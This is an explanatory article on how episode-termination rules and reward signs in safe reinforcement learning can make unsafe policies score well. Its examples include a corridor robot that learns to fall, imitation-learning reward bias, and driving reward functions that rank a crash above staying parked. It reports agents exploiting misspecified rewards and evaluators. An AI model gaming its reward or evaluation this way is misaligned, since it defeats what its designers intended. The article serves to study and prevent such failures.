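# Episode Termination and Reward Shaping in Safe Reinforcement Learning: How Unsafe Policies Come to Score Well

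## Rewards, costs and the end of an episode

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to avoid harm, such as a robot arm striking people nearby or a car leaving the road. Training usually runs in episodes, which are separate attempts at a task that each start afresh, and designers often end an episode as soon as something unsafe happens. If most steps carry a negative reward, ending the episode after a crash spares the agent further negative rewards, so an unsafe agent can finish with a better score than a safe one.

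### States, rewards and returns

At each time step, the agent observes the *state* of its environment (for a car, its position, speed and distance to other vehicles) and picks an *action*, such as braking. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*. A *policy* is the rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in each state. The states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving from one state to another make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, a condition that causes problems when there are time limits.

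The agent's score for an episode is its *return*, the sum of the rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. If an episode has three steps with rewards of −1, −1 and +10, the return is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2 with γ = 0.9, and 8 with γ = 1 (no discounting). Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) explain in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that a γ below 1 keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task might go on for ever. They add that tasks of fixed length don't need discounting, though practitioners often use it there too, to give earlier rewards more weight.

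Most tasks involve chance, so designers rank policies by *expected return*, the average over all the episodes a policy might produce. In practice, they estimate it by running the policy many times and taking the mean. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) treat the rules for ending an episode as part of the problem specification, alongside the reward function, the discount factor and the length of a time step. In their view, researchers who omit any of these from a paper may not have thought the problem through. Changing the ending rules can change which policy is best, even when the rewards stay the same.

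An invented example, the corridor, shows how an unsafe policy can score well. A robot has to reach the far end of a corridor, and each step gives a reward of −1, a *step cost* meant to encourage speed. There is no other reward. The safe route takes 30 steps, for an undiscounted return of −30. A hazard, such as an open stairwell, is five steps from the start, and falling into it ends the episode. A time limit stops the run after 100 steps if the robot has neither arrived nor fallen.

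### Why designers keep cost apart from reward

Nothing in the corridor's reward refers to the stairwell. The designer could subtract points for falling in, or could keep a second account. The second option leads to the *constrained MDP* (CMDP), which adds a *cost* to each step, separate from the reward. The cost may be a simple flag, 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, or a physical quantity such as excess speed. The agent's problem then becomes:

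maximise the expected sum of rewards, subject to: expected sum of costs ≤ d

A person chooses the limit d. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sum reward and cost without discounting over an episode of fixed length. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a paper on motion planning for self-driving cars, discounts both sums and uses a separate discount factor for cost. In the corridor, a fall has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, so the total cost is either 0 or 1 and the expected cost equals the probability of falling. Setting d = 0.05 would tolerate one fall in twenty runs.

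That tolerance applies to the average cost, so a policy can meet it despite a few very bad episodes. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list stricter variants, including a cap on the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds some level and a separate limit for every state. Limits on expected cost are still common, according to Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, although benchmarks set different limits.

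A fixed penalty is simpler than a constraint but may not prevent unsafe policies. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the trips pay well enough, reckless driving may be the most profitable policy. With a constraint, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the training algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that an agent may choose a collision with a penalty of −100 if the expected reward elsewhere is larger.

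Ray and colleagues add that nobody can work out before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. Too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, and too large a one may stop the agent from learning anything. In some problems, no right penalty exists. *Position* (2025), a paper on constraints in deep learning generally, gives a one-dimensional example in which every fixed penalty leads to a solution that either breaks the constraint or satisfies it by more than necessary and performs worse as a result.

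One objection to constraints is that somebody still has to write the cost function, and a mistake there can produce an unsafe agent just as a mistake in the reward can. The CMDP may therefore only move the specification problem from the reward to the cost function. Ray and colleagues conjecture in reply that costs should at least carry over between tasks, since a rule against striking humans applies whatever the robot is building. That is reasonable, but a cost function that is easy to reuse can still be wrong.

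### Why a violation so often ends the episode

An episode in the corridor ends when the robot arrives, falls, or runs out of time. Ending it on arrival or at the time limit needs little justification, and designers have several reasons for ending it at a fall.

Ending an episode early saves computing time. Robohub's *Towards a virtual stuntman* (2018), an article by researchers who trained simulated acrobats, calls early termination "a staple for RL practitioners" because simulating the rest of an attempt is a waste once the character has no chance of success. The researchers' paper, *DeepMimic* (2018), describes a further benefit. Its characters learned to imitate recorded human movements, and an attempt ended when the torso or head touched the ground. Without that rule, most of the early training data would have shown characters struggling on the floor, and the neural network would have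 used much of its capacity to model those states. A character training for a backflip without early termination never learned to flip, and instead fell over and mimed the motion on the ground.

Ending an episode on a violation can also be realistic. A robot that falls down a stairwell will not finish its task, but some machines can recover from a violation. Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026), in *ReBound*, trained one-tenth-scale racing cars on a track walled with duct hose, where a car that hit the wall could usually back away and drive on within a few seconds.

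Ending an episode early can also deter failure. In *DeepMimic*, every step gives a positive reward for matching the reference motion, and a character that falls gets zero for the rest of the episode, so it loses all the reward it could still have received. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025), a system for simulating animal movement, has a running task that works the same way. Each step gives a reward between 0 and 1 according to how close the animal is to a target speed, and a fall ends the episode. A full episode lasts 2,000 steps, so an animal that falls at step 200 forfeits up to 1,800 points. The designer needs no separate penalty for falling, provided that the forfeited rewards are positive.

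### Termination and truncation

When an episode ends, we stop adding up rewards and costs. The ending also changes what the agent learns from its last step, and this effect depends on why the episode ended.

Many algorithms learn a *value function* V(s), an estimate of the return the agent can expect from state s onward. Suppose the agent acts in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′. The algorithm then nudges its estimate for s toward a *target*:

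target = r + γV(s′)

The target combines one real reward with the algorithm's own estimate of all the rewards that follow. Using an estimate to improve an estimate is called *bootstrapping*. In *termination*, the episode ends because the task itself is over, with the goal reached or the robot wrecked. No rewards follow, so the target is r alone. In *truncation*, something outside the task cuts the episode short, such as a time limit that exists only to keep training moving. The robot could have carried on from s′, so the target should still be r + γV(s′).

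Suppose the robot in the corridor reaches a spot 20 steps from the goal on its hundredth step, just as the time limit ends the episode. Suppose also that there is no discounting and the algorithm has already learned the correct value of that spot, −20. The correct target for the step is −1 − 20 = −21, but an algorithm that mistakes the time limit for a termination uses −1, as if the robot had reached the goal. When the robot makes the same move at step 40 of another run, the algorithm uses −21. It is then averaging two conflicting targets for the same state, and the value it learns depends on how often the time limit falls on that move.

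Pardo and colleagues tested what happens when an agent treats a time limit as a real ending. In one experiment, an agent moved around a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in another. Each move earned a reward of −1, and training episodes lasted only three steps. The agent that made this mistake always headed for the nearer goal. With bootstrapping at the time limit, the agent learned to head for the goal worth 50, which is the best policy when time is unlimited. The same correction helped on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. After training on episodes of just 200 steps, the agent could hop for at least a million steps. A third test, closer to the corridor, used a grid with a reward of −1 per step and a limit of 200 steps. The agent learned from a store of its past experience, and its performance fell quickly as the store grew. Once the algorithm bootstrapped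 at the time limit, the size of the store had almost no effect.

Some time limits are part of the task, as in a game that lasts exactly one minute, and reaching one is a true termination. The agent then needs to observe how much time remains, because otherwise identical states have different values when different amounts of time are left. Hiding the remaining time breaks the Markov condition. Pardo and colleagues found that agents that could observe it did better on many standard control tasks and behaved differently near the end. The Hopper agent learned to throw itself forward just before the limit to gain a little extra distance, a "photo finish" that would have become a fall had the simulation continued. This matters for safety because even a correctly specified deadline gives an agent no incentive to account for what happens afterward.

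For years the standard software made the mistake easy. OpenAI Gym, the interface through which most researchers connected agents to environments, reported the end of an episode with a single flag, "done". Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits*, part of the documentation for Gym's maintained successor, shows the faulty line that many programmers wrote:

target = r + γ × (1 − done) × V(s′)

When a single "done" flag switches off the bootstrapped term, the update ignores future rewards at every ending, whatever the cause. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* recounts that in July 2022 the developers looked at the top four Google results for a tutorial on DQN, a popular algorithm, and found that only one correctly distinguished termination from truncation. Version 0.26 replaced "done" with two flags, "terminated" and "truncated", and only the first should now switch off the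 bootstrapped term. The developers chose a change that would break old code because a compatible one would have let the error continue unnoticed.

Even with separate flags for termination and truncation, the designer must decide which one to set for a safety violation, since many violations could fit either. Gymnasium's *Env* reference page gives walking into lava as an example of termination but suggests truncation for a robot that physically goes out of bounds.

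Whether the end of an episode is marked as a termination or a truncation can affect what an agent learns, even when the reward stays the same. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) studied agents that learn from a supervisor with an emergency stop. In one test on a simulated lunar lander, they set the extra reward for a stop to zero, so training should have left the original policy unchanged. When each stop was marked as a termination, the agent still learned to avoid stops, and its rate of successful landings collapsed. The researchers instead mark stops as truncations, which restores the γV(s′) term to the target.

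Honda and colleagues calculated the size of this effect for their racing cars. When the algorithm treats a collision as terminal, it discards all the value the car would have gathered after recovering. They call this loss a "hidden collision penalty" because it appears nowhere in the reward function. In reality the collision only delays that value, and a recovery of n steps reduces it by a fraction 1 − γⁿ. With γ = 0.99 and a recovery of 40 steps, or two seconds on their car, the reduction is about a third, whereas the terminal target removes all of the later value. Their cars learned to drive faster with the corrected target than with conventional ones, although the method also included a second change, to stabilise learning.

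### The absorbing state

Episodes of different lengths are awkward to compare, but we can treat them as equally long by imagining that the agent enters an *absorbing state* when an episode terminates. The agent can never leave this state and receives a fixed reward, normally zero, at every further step. Machado introduces absorbing states in *CMPUT 365*, a university course on reinforcement learning, so that one formula for the return can cover both tasks that end and tasks that do not.

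If we pad both corridor runs to the full 100 steps, the safe run has thirty rewards of −1 followed by seventy zeros, and the fall into the stairwell has five rewards of −1 followed by ninety-five zeros. The padding changes neither return, but it shows that ending an episode implicitly gives a reward of zero for every remaining step. Zero is a poor reward when every other step gives +1, but it is the best one available in the corridor, where every other step gives −1.

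## Why ending an episode early can raise the return

An agent that maximises return will learn to fall, because zero is the best reward available in the corridor. The agent has learned correctly, since falling is the best policy under the designer's rules.

### When ending is worth more than continuing

Let E be the value that the rules assign to an ended episode, and let C be the return the agent can expect if it carries on from its present state. E is zero by default. If the designer charges a terminal penalty of P points for a violation, E is −P instead. Leaving discounting aside for now, the agent gains by ending the episode whenever

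(rewards on the way to the ending) + E > C

The difference between the two sides is the *termination incentive*. If every step has a negative reward, C is negative in every state and under every policy, so continuing always returns less than the zero that follows termination.

This inequality does not take safety into account. It explains why a step cost works, since the robot hurries to the goal to stop the losses. But falling into the stairwell also stops the losses, and it takes less time than reaching the goal.

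From the start of the corridor, falling returns −5, the safe route returns −30, and waiting until the time limit returns −100. The termination incentive, measured against the safe route, is 25 points. It grows as the robot gets closer to the stairwell. After four steps the robot is at the edge, and falling takes one more step, which returns −1. If the robot has to retrace its path before taking the safe route, turning back returns −4 − 30 = −34, so the incentive is 33 points. The incentive shrinks along the safe route. When the robot has three steps left to the goal, its expected return is −3, and no stairwell behind it is close enough for falling to return more.

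The fault depends on the layout of the building as well as on the reward. If the stairwell were 40 steps from the start, falling would return −40 and the safe route would have the higher return. A designer who tested the reward in that building would see the robot take the safe route, and could then use the same reward in a building where the robot learns to fall.

The problem can arise even in the 40-step building, because C depends on what the agent can currently do. Early in training, a robot that has not yet found the goal wanders until the time limit and can expect about −100, so a fall at −40 is a large improvement. The best policy is safe, but the first improvement the robot finds may be unsafe, and a learner that changes its policy in small steps can get stuck with the unsafe policy.

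*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows this on an inverted pendulum, a pole that a controller must keep upright. When the controller minimised costs and failure ended the episode, ending the episode as early as possible was a local optimum (a solution better than its neighbours, though not the best overall). Early termination added local optima to the cost-minimising problem, but it made the problem of maximising positive rewards smoother and easier. The paper suggests a terminal penalty or an alive bonus as a remedy, and adds that early termination can do harm when a reward mixes poorly balanced positive and negative terms.

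Discounting makes the gap smaller without closing it. A run of T steps at −1 each has a discounted return of

G = −(1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, falling gives a return of about −4.9 and the safe route gives about −26.0. Even with γ = 0.5, which makes the agent very short-sighted, falling gives −1.94 and the safe route −2.00. Each extra step adds another negative term, however small, so the shorter run always scores higher.

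The value of waiting depends on how the time limit is treated. An evaluator would record the discounted sum over 100 steps, which is −63.4. A learner that correctly treats the time limit as a truncation will instead estimate the value of an endless series of −1s, which is −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. Without discounting, that series has no finite value. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) reports this problem in a grid world, where a bad policy could avoid every ending for ever and so had a value of minus infinity. The paper applies a discount factor of 0.999, which keeps the values finite and barely affects the value of a policy that finishes quickly.

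### Adding the same amount to every reward

If a reward of −1 per step makes falling attractive, an obvious repair is to make the steps positive. Suppose the designer adds a constant k to every reward. An episode of T steps then has the undiscounted return

G′ = G + kT

Longer episodes receive more of the added reward. With k = 2, each step in the corridor gives a reward of +1, so the return is +5 for falling, +30 for the safe route and +100 for waiting. The robot no longer falls, but it waits in the corridor until time runs out instead of going to the goal. Knox and colleagues give the same example in a simple grid, where changing the step reward from −1 to +1 changes the task from reaching the goal to avoiding it.

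No choice of k gives the safe route the highest return. Each run's return is (k − 1) × T, so the shortest run scores highest if k is below 1, the longest scores highest if k is above 1, and all three tie at zero if k is exactly 1. The safe route takes 30 steps, more than the fall and fewer than the wait. To favour it, the reward has to differ between reaching the goal and falling. A bonus of more than 25 points for reaching the goal would be enough here, as would a large enough terminal penalty for the fall. An alive bonus alone would not, because it only changes k.

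Adding a constant to the reward at each step can change how policies rank in the corridor. The added reward stops when the episode ends, so episodes of different lengths receive different totals. If all episodes have equal length, each return rises by the same total and the ranking doesn't change. Knox and colleagues note that this holds for tasks of fixed length and for tasks that never end.

As before, we can pad the corridor runs to 100 steps so that they have equal length, provided that we also raise the reward in the absorbing state by k. The last column of the table shows the result.

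| Behaviour | Steps | Return at −1 per step | Same, γ = 0.99 | Add 2 to step rewards only | Add 2 to step and absorbing rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | 5 | −5 | −4.9 | +5 | +195 |
| Safe route | 30 | −30 | −26.0 | +30 | +170 |
| Wait | 100 | −100 | −63.4 | +100 | +100 |

In the last column, the fall earns 5 points before the ending and 2 × 95 = 190 after it. As at the outset, it ranks first, 25 points ahead of the safe route. Shifting everything consistently therefore leaves the original problem unchanged.

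The arithmetic is easier to see with a general absorbing reward, a. Over N steps in total, an episode that ends after T steps returns

aN + (r₁ − a) + (r₂ − a) + … + (r_T − a)

The first term is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies depends on how far each step's reward lies above or below the absorbing reward. In the corridor, each step's reward is 1 point below the absorbing reward, so shorter episodes have higher returns. Adding 2 to the step rewards but not to the absorbing reward puts each step 1 point above it, and longer episodes then have higher returns.

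Even an absorbing reward of zero is a judgement about what the time after the episode is worth, and Knox and colleagues point out that people may not share it. If finishing a task frees an agent to do other useful work, for example, the time afterwards is worth more than nothing. If a robot is left lying at the bottom of a stairwell, that time is worth less than nothing. The corridor's rules assign zero in both cases.

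A designer can also deliberately choose the sign of the rewards. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) describes a method that learns a reward function and can force its outputs to be all positive or all negative. For a landing task, the researchers chose negative rewards because an ending generally meant success and they did not want the agent to prolong the episode. Negative rewards make sense if nearly all endings are good, but in the corridor, where the bad ending is closer than the good one, they lead to the fall.

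### Reward range and an agent's attitude to its own ending

A reward as crude as the one in the toy corridor can mislead even a very capable agent. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove this for AIXI in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. AIXI is an idealised mathematical model of a general reinforcement learner that can learn any environment a computer could simulate. No computer can run it, but researchers use it to reason about what very capable agents would do.

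AIXI predicts its next observation and reward with a *semimeasure*, a set of probabilities that may add up to less than 1. If the probabilities of all possible next observations add up to 0.9, the remaining 0.1 is not assigned to any observation. Martin and colleagues interpret this shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it receives nothing more and takes no further action.

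The paper then compares this model of death with a second one, in which the agent enters an absorbing state and receives a reward of zero forever. Every policy has the same value under both models. The proof splits the expected return into histories in which the agent is alive and histories in which it has died. The second group contributes only zeros, so dropping it doesn't change the return. An agent under the first model therefore behaves as if death were worth zero, even though its design doesn't specify that value.

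Two further theorems concern a version of the agent that has an exact model of its environment. Both assume that rewards are bounded and that the agent always has at least one action with nonzero value.

- If no reward is negative, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death. Death is worth 0, and by assumption some other action is worth something other than 0, which must then be a positive amount.
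- If all rewards are negative and some action leads to certain, immediate death, the agent takes such an action. Every other action has a negative value, so 0 is the maximum.

The researchers sometimes state the second result for "non-positive" rewards, but the proof needs rewards strictly below zero, because an agent that could receive zero reward forever would have no reason to prefer death.

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst outcome for this agent. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes death the best outcome, because the other rewards then lie between −1 and 0 while the implicit reward for death stays at zero, as in the corridor example. Martin and colleagues describe the reward range as, in a sense, a parameter for the agent's drive to preserve itself.

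Unlike the corridor example, the theorems cover only death on the next step. When a hazard is five steps away, predicting the agent's choice means comparing the total reward of each route. If each step towards the stairwell carried a 10-point penalty, an agent would take the safe route even if all its rewards were negative. The theorems also leave out rewards of mixed sign, which are common in practice. With such rewards, the agent's behaviour depends on its state, so the inequality between E and C has to be checked in each state.

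The sign of the rewards can matter even when an action only risks ending the episode. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe a "perilous" environment with two actions. The safe action always pays 1. The risky action has a 50% chance of ending the episode each time the agent chooses it, and otherwise pays 2. Successive rewards have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe action. If the rewards are instead −1 and −2, the values become −1 and −2/3, and the agent chooses the risky action even though its penalty per step is twice as large.

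Wyeth and Hutter also question whether the missing probability should count as death, since they know of no strong argument that it tends to match an actual chance of dying. As an alternative, they treat it as ignorance about what happens next and value each policy by the worst case consistent with what the agent knows. When rewards are never negative and can be zero, the worst case is a string of zeros, and the new rule agrees with the old one. With negative rewards, the two rules differ. Under the new one, a fall would be worth as little as the worst possible continuation, so the agent would have nothing to gain from falling. Wyeth and Hutter do not claim that such pessimism is justified in general, only that it is one consistent way to handle the missing probability.

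An agent trained over many episodes in a simulator can discover the incentive to end them early more easily than AIXI, which has a single life. Martin and colleagues show that the longer AIXI survives in a risky environment, the more it believes the environment to be safe, because it could learn otherwise only by dying. A robot in the corridor starts again after each fall. Its training data soon contain many falls, each followed by no further losses, so it can learn that falling raises its return.

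Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers might use this effect. An agent with negative rewards would have a built-in reason to destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself to a dangerous level. Unlike other proposed "tripwires", this one would not need a written condition that a clever agent could get around. They concede that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk and that it is hard to design a safe way for it to destroy itself. One likely reason, seen in the corridor example, is that the agent will look for whichever ending gives it the highest return, which may not be the one its designers prepared.

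### When the agent learns its reward

In the cases so far, a person chose the reward and could have noticed that every step was negative. In *imitation learning*, the agent learns from an expert's demonstrations, and some methods also produce a reward function. The software typically learns rewards for ordinary steps but leaves the value of a terminal state at zero. The incentive to end an episode early then depends on the sign of the learned rewards, which no person chose.

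In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found this fault in a family of methods that includes generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). GAIL trains a classifier, the *discriminator*, to estimate the probability D that a step came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent earns reward for steps that look like the expert's, but programmers have used several formulas to compute that reward from D.

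| Reward per step | Sign | Value at D = 0.5 | Tendency if endings are worth zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | Always positive | +0.69 | Longer episodes |
| log D | Always negative | −0.69 | Shorter episodes |
| log D − log(1 − D) | Either | 0 | Shorter episodes early in training |

All three formulas rise with D, so they all reward resemblance to the expert, but they give zero reward at different values of D. Suppose the discriminator has learned nothing and outputs 0.5 for every step in the corridor, so the demonstrations have no effect on what the robot does. Under the second formula, the return is −3.5 for falling and −20.8 for the safe route, so the robot falls. Under the first formula, the signs flip and the robot loiters.

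The third formula, from a related method called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), can give rewards of either sign, but Kostrikov and colleagues found that they tend to be negative at the start of training. The discriminator can easily tell an untrained agent's clumsy steps from the expert's, so D is close to zero and the rewards are well below zero. Agents often respond by ending the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

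The researchers' example for the positive formula has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A second policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. The discriminator gives the backward move a reward near zero because the expert never makes it. Moves from 1 to 2 make up half the steps of both policies, so D is 0.5 for them. The final move makes up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the looping policy's, so its D is 2/3. With base-10 logarithms, as in the paper, the rewards for these two moves are 0.301 and 0.477. At γ = 0.99, the return is about 0.77 for the expert and about 1.06 for the looping policy.

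The loop scores higher than the expert's path because it collects the first reward twice. For the expert's path to score higher, the reward for going from 1 to 2 would have to be less than about 2% of the reward for reaching the goal, but in the example it is 63%. An agent that follows its learned reward will therefore circle near the goal, even if the discriminator is better trained.

Kostrikov and colleagues also trained an agent without any demonstrations, fixing the discriminator's output at 0.5. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episodes end when it falls. The positive formula then gave the same reward for every step, so the agent could increase its return only by staying up longer. It still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, and beat an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly.

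The same positive formula failed when a simulated robot arm had to reach one of three blocks on a table as quickly as possible. With 600 demonstrations and no special treatment of endings, the agent completely failed to recover the expert's behaviour. The researchers fixed this by learning a reward for the absorbing state as well as for the other states. They added a flag to each state to mark whether the episode had ended, so that the discriminator could compare the expert's endings with the agent's. With this change, the arm learned quickly from demonstrations people had recorded in virtual reality.

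That remedy leaves a gap for safety. In the researchers' implementation, the absorbing state contains only the flag, with every other number set to zero. The discriminator therefore receives the same input after a fall as after an arrival, and only the last step before the ending distinguishes them. The corridor has these two terminal states, and its safety problem is entirely a matter of which one the agent reaches. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) sketches a theoretical explanation of why the existing reward functions fail when a task has several terminal states, and proposes a different reward function.

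### High scores for the wrong reason

Because an agent with no demonstrations gets a third of the way to expert performance on Hopper, some of any imitation method's published score on that task may come from the sign of its rewards. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built a pair of small tasks in *DERAIL* to isolate that effect.

EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm− each have three states and last at most ten steps. The agent can move between the first two states until time runs out, or step from the second into a terminal state and end the episode. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the best policy is to keep going, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the best policy is to end the episode as soon as possible. An algorithm that learns from the expert should do well on both tasks. One that merely favours long episodes will do well only on EarlyTerm+, and one that favours short episodes will do well only on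 EarlyTerm−.

The researchers trained each algorithm 15 times from different random starting points, for 500,000 steps each, and scaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the expert scored 1. They tested three publicly available implementations of GAIL. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while the third did the opposite. All three implement the same algorithm, but a researcher who tried only one task could have concluded that one implementation was excellent and another broken, or the reverse, depending on the task.

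Freire and colleagues also tested a method that fits a reward function to a judge's choices between pairs of short behaviour segments. On the EarlyTerm tasks its results varied widely, with some runs at expert level and others no better than random. The implementation compared segments of equal length and did not account for some behaviour ending the episode. Since every step in these tasks is worth the same, the comparisons provided no information, and the agent kept its initial reward function. Success depended on whether that function's random initial values happened to favour the right episode length.

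Knox and colleagues explain why this is more than a programming slip. The usual model assumes that the probability of preferring segment A to segment B depends only on the difference between their summed rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(sum of A − sum of B)

The logistic function turns the difference between two segments' total rewards into a probability between 0 and 1. If both segments have n steps, adding k to every reward adds kn to both totals, so the difference and the probability stay the same. Comparing segments of equal length therefore can't distinguish a reward of −1 per step from a reward of +1 per step, no matter how many comparisons are made. In the corridor, the robot falls under the first reward and loiters under the second.

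One partial fix is to hold the absorbing reward at zero and include some segments that end early, so that they contain steps after the ending. Adding a constant to all the other rewards would then be detectable. The researchers tested this on a delivery task in which the episode ends with +50 at the destination or −50 on hitting a sheep, and ordinary moves have negative rewards. When they removed the early-ending segments from the human preference data, the usual model's performance dropped severely.

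They prefer to change the model of how people judge. They use *regret* instead of summed reward, where regret is the amount by which a segment's decisions fall short of the best available ones. A constant that changes which decisions are best also changes the regrets, so the comparisons carry the missing information. The regret model did about as well with or without the early-ending segments. But it assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which is less likely in fields they know little about.

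The maintainers of imitation, a software library for these methods, are stricter and warn that evaluation on tasks with variable episode length can be "deeply misleading". Their examples are MountainCar, where an underpowered car must get up a hill and the episode ends on success, and CartPole, where a cart must balance a pole and the episode ends on failure. An algorithm can solve either one just by learning whether rewards should be negative or positive. By default, the library raises an error instead of training GAIL, AIRL or the comparison method on such tasks.

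The maintainers think that learning the absorbing reward makes the comparison between algorithms fairer but not informative, because every algorithm can then exploit the ending rule equally well. They allow exceptions, such as a task where a robot hand has to solve a Rubik's cube and the episode ends when the robot falls over. The ending rule then reveals very little about how to solve the cube. This seems right, but it is less reassuring for safety research, where the behaviour under study is often avoiding the event that ends the episode.

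### A faulty learner and a faulty evaluator

A designer can make the corridor mistake by training an agent on a return that favours falling, or an evaluator can make it by ranking finished policies by such a return, even if the agents were not trained on it.

The learner's version can survive the addition of a safety constraint. Suppose the designer leaves the reward alone and again sets the cost limit d to 0.05. A policy that falls with probability p and otherwise takes the safe route has an expected return of

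−5p − 30(1 − p) = −30 + 25p

The return rises with p, so the best permitted policy falls exactly 5% of the time, for an expected return of −28.75. The designer may have meant the 5% as an allowance for accidents, but the agent gets a higher return by using all of it, even if it could walk the corridor perfectly every time. A limit of zero would remove the falls in this example, but only the constraint would prevent them, because falling would still raise the return.

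Evaluation can reward early termination even when training gave the robot no incentive to end episodes early. For example, suppose two robots learned to walk the corridor by copying a careful human, without any reward. The first always arrives, while the second has poor balance and falls down the stairwell in 20% of runs. If an evaluator then scores both at −1 per step, the first averages −30 and the second −25. The second robot ranks higher, and each additional percentage point of falls would raise its average score by a quarter of a point.

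Fixing one version of the problem may not fix the other. Marking a fall as a truncation, as Pronovost and colleagues do for emergency stops, changes only the learner's target. They also have a theoretical reason to prefer this, since ending the episode at a stop changes the transition probabilities of the decision process, which their proofs require to stay fixed. But an evaluator adds up the rewards the agent received, and that sum is −5 whichever flag the software sets. The learner's new target also has a weakness in the corridor, because no episode continues from the bottom of the stairwell, so the algorithm never gets data to correct the value estimate that the target now includes.

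If the designer and evaluator use the same return, the results can look like a success. At first the robot wanders until the time limit and scores −100. With training, its episodes get shorter and its score rises to −5. The curve for a robot learning to reach the goal would have the same shape but level off at −30. An evaluator could detect the fault from the episode length, but only if they knew that the safe route takes 30 steps and that the robot cannot reach the goal in five.

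## Documented cases: driving rewards, robot arms and games

A crash can raise the return for several reasons, and only some involve the end of the episode. The rewards collected before the crash may outweigh the collision penalty, or a game may offer extra points after a death. The termination incentive refers only to cases where the agent gains from the ending itself because continuing would be worth less. Researchers have reported all three, but not always in enough detail to tell them apart.

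### A parked car and a crash

Knox and colleagues looked for unsafe preferences in published reward functions without training any driving agents themselves. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, they gathered 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and studied ten in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, ending rules and step length, so they wrote to the other research teams for the missing details.

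Their simplest test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost everyone would choose the parked car, so a sound reward function should give it the higher return. The test could not apply to one of the ten papers because its cars could not collide. Seven of the other nine reward functions gave the crash the higher return.

The table gives estimated undiscounted returns. Knox and colleagues assumed good driving before the crash, and a 1 km route where they could not work out the real length.

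| Driving task | Crash halfway | Parked | Safe arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short drive through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Turn at an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | +0.8 |
| Roundabout | +602 | −50 | +1,225 |
| Town, with a motion planner | +175 | −3,711 | +550 |
| Town, reward based on distance | +501 | 0 | +1,003 |
| Town, reward based on speed | +16,900 | 0 | +36,000 |
| Town, reward for matching a target speed | +599 | +25 | +1,200 |
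| Highway | +674 | 0 | +1,358 |
| Racing game | +532,980 | 0 | +1,065,960 |

Only the first two rows pass. (The paper prints −515.71 for the crash in the first row, but its formula gives −2,342, which also agrees with its later results.)

All seven failing reward functions give the crash a positive return, because the cars earn so much on the way that the collision penalty hardly matters. The corridor robot, by contrast, crashes to stop its losses. With the distance-based reward, the car earns a point per metre, or 500 points in half a kilometre, and loses 0.00002 points for wrecking the car and 2 for leaving the lane. With the speed-based reward, a car travelling at 60 km/h earns 60 points every tenth of a second, so it recovers the 100-point penalty for hitting a pedestrian in two tenths of a second. The racing game has no collision penalty.

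In every row, a safe arrival returns more than a crash, so a car that could drive perfectly would gain nothing by crashing. The danger is in how these reward functions rank imperfect cars, because the seven that fail rank a car that crashes halfway through every trip above one that stays parked.

Only two of the seven, the roundabout and the town with a motion planner, penalize the parked car for standing still. At the roundabout, the crash would still win by 602 to 0 without the penalty. In the town, the parked car would easily beat the crash if it weren't penalized. Over six minutes, it earns 2,700 points for keeping its distance from other vehicles, but loses about 6,000 for failing to match its desired speed, 360 for covering no ground and 50 when time runs out.

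These two reward functions could also lead a car that has not yet learned to drive to crash in order to end the episode, the same fault as in the corridor. In the town, the car loses about 10 points for each second it stands still and 50 points for a collision, the same penalty as for running out of time. Crashing immediately therefore loses fewer points than standing still for more than about five seconds. At the roundabout, the threshold is 11 seconds, because the car loses 1 point for each second it waits and 11 points for a collision and the accompanying lane departure. This follows from the published rules, but Knox and colleagues do not report that any car learned to do it.

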